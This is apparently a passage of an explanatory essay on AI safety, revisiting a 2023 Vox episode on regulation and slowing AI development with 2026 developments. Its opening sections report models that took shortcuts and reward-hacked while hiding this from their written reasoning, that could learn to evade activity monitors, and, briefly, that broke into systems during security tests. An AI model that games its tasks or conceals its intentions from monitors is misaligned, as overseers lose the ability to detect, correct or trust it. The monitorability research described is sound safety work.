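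A model's written reasoning may be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model produces it while working on the problem and often uses it to reach the answer. OpenAI's researchers commonly found passages where a model stated a plan to subvert its task. But a model can leave things out of its written reasoning, and training can make the omissions worse.

Google found out how much worse by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, which was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. They come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

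The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of the shortcuts it took at the beginning of the run and 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was becoming more honest.

If those signs rose in proportion to the shortcuts themselves, the model took roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

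Google also examined a comparable run from after it had stopped making the reasoning visible in training. In that run, the model wrote about shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, though two small runs cannot establish how large the effect would be in a leading model. When OpenAI's researchers had earlier penalised a model for bad intentions in its reasoning, it similarly learned to hide them and kept cheating. Google now cites its accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

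A model's written reasoning may become misleading even when developers don't try to shape it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that trained openly available models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their earlier behaviour. Developers don't use this penalty to make reasoning look innocent, but the models trained with it learned to cheat while writing as if they were really solving the problem.

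More capable models may also have less need to write down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

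Investigators can still use a model's written reasoning by checking it against other evidence. Anthropic's researchers treat it cautiously and look at what the model does in similar runs, or when they change part of the situation. This is how the company found that Mythos 5's talk of a simulation did not adequately explain its break-ins. Such comparisons take time, though, and a monitor meant to stop an agent before it does harm may have only seconds.

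Anthropic's interpretability team therefore wants monitors that inspect a network's internal activity directly to catch intentions the model never writes down. These monitors would still depend on researchers interpreting that activity correctly. If developers trained a model to avoid setting off the monitors, it might also learn to hide its intentions from them, much as the model in Google's accident stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

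## Could regulation or a slowdown make up for the lack of understanding?

Samuel and Hassenfeld turn to politics because neither interpretability nor AI monitors looked like an easy solution in 2023. Samuel wants to reduce the power and reach of certain kinds of AI. Governments could make companies show that a product is safe before selling it, or slow the whole field down.

### Proof before sale

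Samuel points to the European Union as a model. It was still negotiating its AI Act when Vox released the episode. The law would require companies that offer AI for especially risky purposes to prove that it is safe. Hassenfeld says this could mean testing for bias, involving people in building and monitoring the system, or reasonably demonstrating that it won't cause harm. A drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a medicine, and Samuel asks why AI should be different.

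Hassenfeld sees two difficulties with regulation. First, the FDA has an agreed way to assess a medicine's dangers in advance, the clinical trial, but researchers often discover what an AI can do only after its release. If even the experts don't understand an AI, a company may have no way to prove it is safe. Second, governments have a poor record of holding big technology companies to account.

The first difficulty weakens the comparison with medicine less than Hassenfeld suggests. Regulators approve some drugs that nobody fully understands, because they can measure a drug's effects on patients in a trial without knowing how it produces them. The same approach can work for an AI with a narrow job. For example, testers could give a hiring tool thousands of pairs of résumés that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. Testing works much less well for a chatbot,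 because people may ask it for anything and no test can cover every request.

Even tests that perfectly resemble real use can't rule out rare failures. If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, according to the episode. If each had asked one question, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 1,000 failures. Drug trials have the same statistical limit, but Bowman feared that capable models might behave differently because they recognise a test, which a drug can't do.

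The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the duties closest to Samuel's idea still don't apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The EU said it postponed the duties because national authorities were not ready, and neither were the technical standards, which are the agreed tests that Hassenfeld said AI lacked.

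When the duties do apply, they will be less strict than those for drug approval. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their products themselves. They check their quality management, technical documentation and design process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Biometric systems need an outside assessment unless the maker has fully applied official standards, and the Commission may later extend outside checks to other uses. If Amazon had wanted to sell its hiring tool in Europe under these rules, it would have judged for itself whether the tool complied.

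There is also a grace period, which gives companies a reason to launch early. If a company lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

The United States has moved closer to a system of approval before release, though it officially has none. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

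These cases show that a government can stop powerful companies quickly when it wants to, but they don't provide the kind of proof Samuel had in mind. To give that proof, a company would need to know what it had to demonstrate, and The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

### The ban Samuel rejects

Hassenfeld says that effective regulation looked so difficult that one major researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in Time magazine for an indefinite ban on AI research. Yudkowsky, who had worked on advanced AI since 2001, published the op-ed on 29 March 2023 in response to an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk, according to Business Insider. Yudkowsky thought it asked for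 far too little. He argued that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every sale of the chips that train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over time, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His proposal is narrower than a ban on all AI research, but its enforcement is much harsher than anything the episode mentions.

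Samuel objects that a ban would give up AI's potential benefits, such as new drugs and economic growth that could reduce poverty if people managed it wisely. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection in his op-ed, where he considered an exception for AI trained solely on problems in biology, though he would drop the exception if it complicated the ban at all.

The argument depends on how likely Yudkowsky's forecast is, because if it were right, nobody would live to enjoy the benefits that a slowdown would give up. In *The case for slowing down AI*, a March 2023 essay for Vox, Samuel calls the destruction of humanity by AI speculative but "not out of the question". The essay cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

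### Four ways to slow down

Samuel favours a slowdown, and the episode mentions four ways to bring one about. For a few years, developers could stop trying to make AI more capable. Governments could make it harder to get the chips that large systems need, or give more money to academic researchers, who don't have the same profit motive as companies. Or companies could keep developing AI but delay releasing the results.

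A pause on new capabilities would give researchers the most time. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, told Samuel that in an ideal world developers would stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years. Society could get used to the existing systems, and experts could study their safety until they were learning little more. Developers would then make AI slightly more powerful and pause again.

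Cotra was wary of a single long pause because computers would keep getting faster in the meantime, and AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended. Limits on chips would reduce that danger by holding back computing power, though better algorithms would gradually make those limits less effective.

Samuel's essay suggests national research clouds that would give university researchers free or cheap computing power. By 2023, large AI experiments needed more than 300,000 times as much computing power as a decade earlier, and few academics could afford it. Giving them access might improve understanding of AI, but on its own it wouldn't make any company slow down.

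Delaying release would give experts time to discover a system's abilities before millions of people do, which partly answers Hassenfeld's complaint about regulation. But a delay would not prevent accidents inside the laboratory, such as Claude's break-ins during security tests.

### Is progress inevitable?

Technologists in Silicon Valley often told Samuel that if they didn't build something, somebody else would. In her essay, she responds with examples from Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium and then agreed on rules for their experiments. Both cases show that people can hold back a technology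 for years, though the vaccine ban also shows that delay can lead to deaths.

In the episode, Samuel uses human cloning as an example of technological restraint. Grace considers it a particularly good example because countries have barely pursued cloning, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

But cloning is much easier to forgo. A cloned child would take about two decades to grow up, so a country that refrained would not quickly fall behind its rivals. A company can sell a better AI model immediately. Samuel's essay quotes an estimate that the market for generative AI could exceed $100 billion by the end of the decade. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that in September 2026 Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Samuel also concedes that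 the technology industry has nothing comparable to biomedicine's ethics boards and tradition of doing no harm.

Her essay contains a closer but less encouraging precedent. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret. After the discovery of fission in 1938, he persuaded some other scientists not to publish their findings. This restraint gave way to fear of a German bomb, and Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme, which became the Manhattan Project. Piper describes armies as having much the same fear of rivals when it comes to AI.

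### What if China doesn't slow down?

A Microsoft executive told Samuel in February 2023 that the United States could not risk slowing down because its Chinese competitors wouldn't. Samuel's essay includes several counterarguments. Helen Toner of Georgetown University compared AI to electricity, which has so many uses that it makes little sense to ask who gets it first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thought China might even move more slowly than the United States, because its government wants technology it can control.

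Grace argues that slowing down can make sense even in a real race. A country that takes time to make AI safer may lose, but the winner can adopt some of its safety work. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win, and the winner's AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, each has a 25 percent chance of winning safely. Now suppose that if one slows down to work on safety, its rival is certain to win but the risk of catastrophe falls to 25 percent. The rival then has a 75 percent chance of winning safely.

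With these invented numbers, and a catastrophe valued at zero, slowing down is better if the country values a safe victory by its rival more than half as much as its own. People who think an AI-powered authoritarian state would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will still want to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

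Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In her essay, Samuel had considered chip controls as a way to slow China down if diplomacy failed, but warned that they might make diplomacy harder.

### Can researchers make AI safe without building it?

Some developers told Samuel that they had to work with advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. They argued that people who travelled by horse and cart could not have written good safety rules for cars. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, thought those people could at least have come up with seat belts or agreed which side of the road to drive on. Cotra and Grace added that the systems of 2023 already gave researchers plenty to study.

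Later events partly support the developers. An early chatbot could not have published malicious software and used stolen login details to enter a company's database, so nobody could have studied that failure in one. This justifies examining each new model carefully before building a stronger one, but it doesn't justify building them as fast as possible.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a more sophisticated version of the objection, in which safety work is most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, so the best plan might be to get as close as possible and then stop. But developers would have to know where to stop, and Yudkowsky warns in his op-ed that a lab could cross a critical line without noticing.

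### What voters wanted

The rebroadcast on *Today, Explained* quotes a poll in which 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023, the week the episode came out. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned the poll and published the results in a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*.

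Whether a majority supports a slowdown depends on the question. In a Public First poll from the period, collected by AI Impacts, 33 percent wanted to slow down, 39 percent wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11 percent wanted to accelerate. In another 2023 survey, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49 percent thought development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow. In all three polls, supporters of a slowdown clearly outnumbered people who wanted more speed.

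### When companies ask for limits

OpenAI and other AI companies were calling for regulation in 2023, which made Samuel suspicious. She compared them to Mark Zuckerberg, who went to Washington and said Facebook wanted rules too. Many politicians thought his proposals were vague and self-serving. On this "cynical read", companies accept some regulation but keep control of their data, reveal little and avoid external auditors. They still make the decisions and keep the profits, while the public gets the impression that politicians are in charge.

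The companies' requests have since become much more specific. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei argued that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with what the models could do.

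On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators inside the companies. To limit how quickly AI can improve itself, the law would also make a company that trains a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios.

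The wait is meant to stop AI models from building their successors faster and faster. Suppose the first new model takes 120 days to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would then take about 240 days. A 90-day wait before each would stretch this to 1,140 days, or just over three years. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

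Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which would bring the total in the same example to 380 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days wholly inadequate and compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

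David Sacks, a White House adviser, attacked the November plan from the opposite direction, calling it "regulatory capture", which means companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. Samuel had a similar suspicion, but feared that the rules would be too weak to restrain the companies that asked for them. Strict rules can also serve those companies, if they can afford the audits and smaller competitors can't.

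By Samuel's standard, Amodei's plan is better than what she remembered from Zuckerberg, because it includes the external auditors she expected companies to avoid. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. But its commitments so far are voluntary, and it chose the 14 days itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the leading company should decide how fast the whole industry moves. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.
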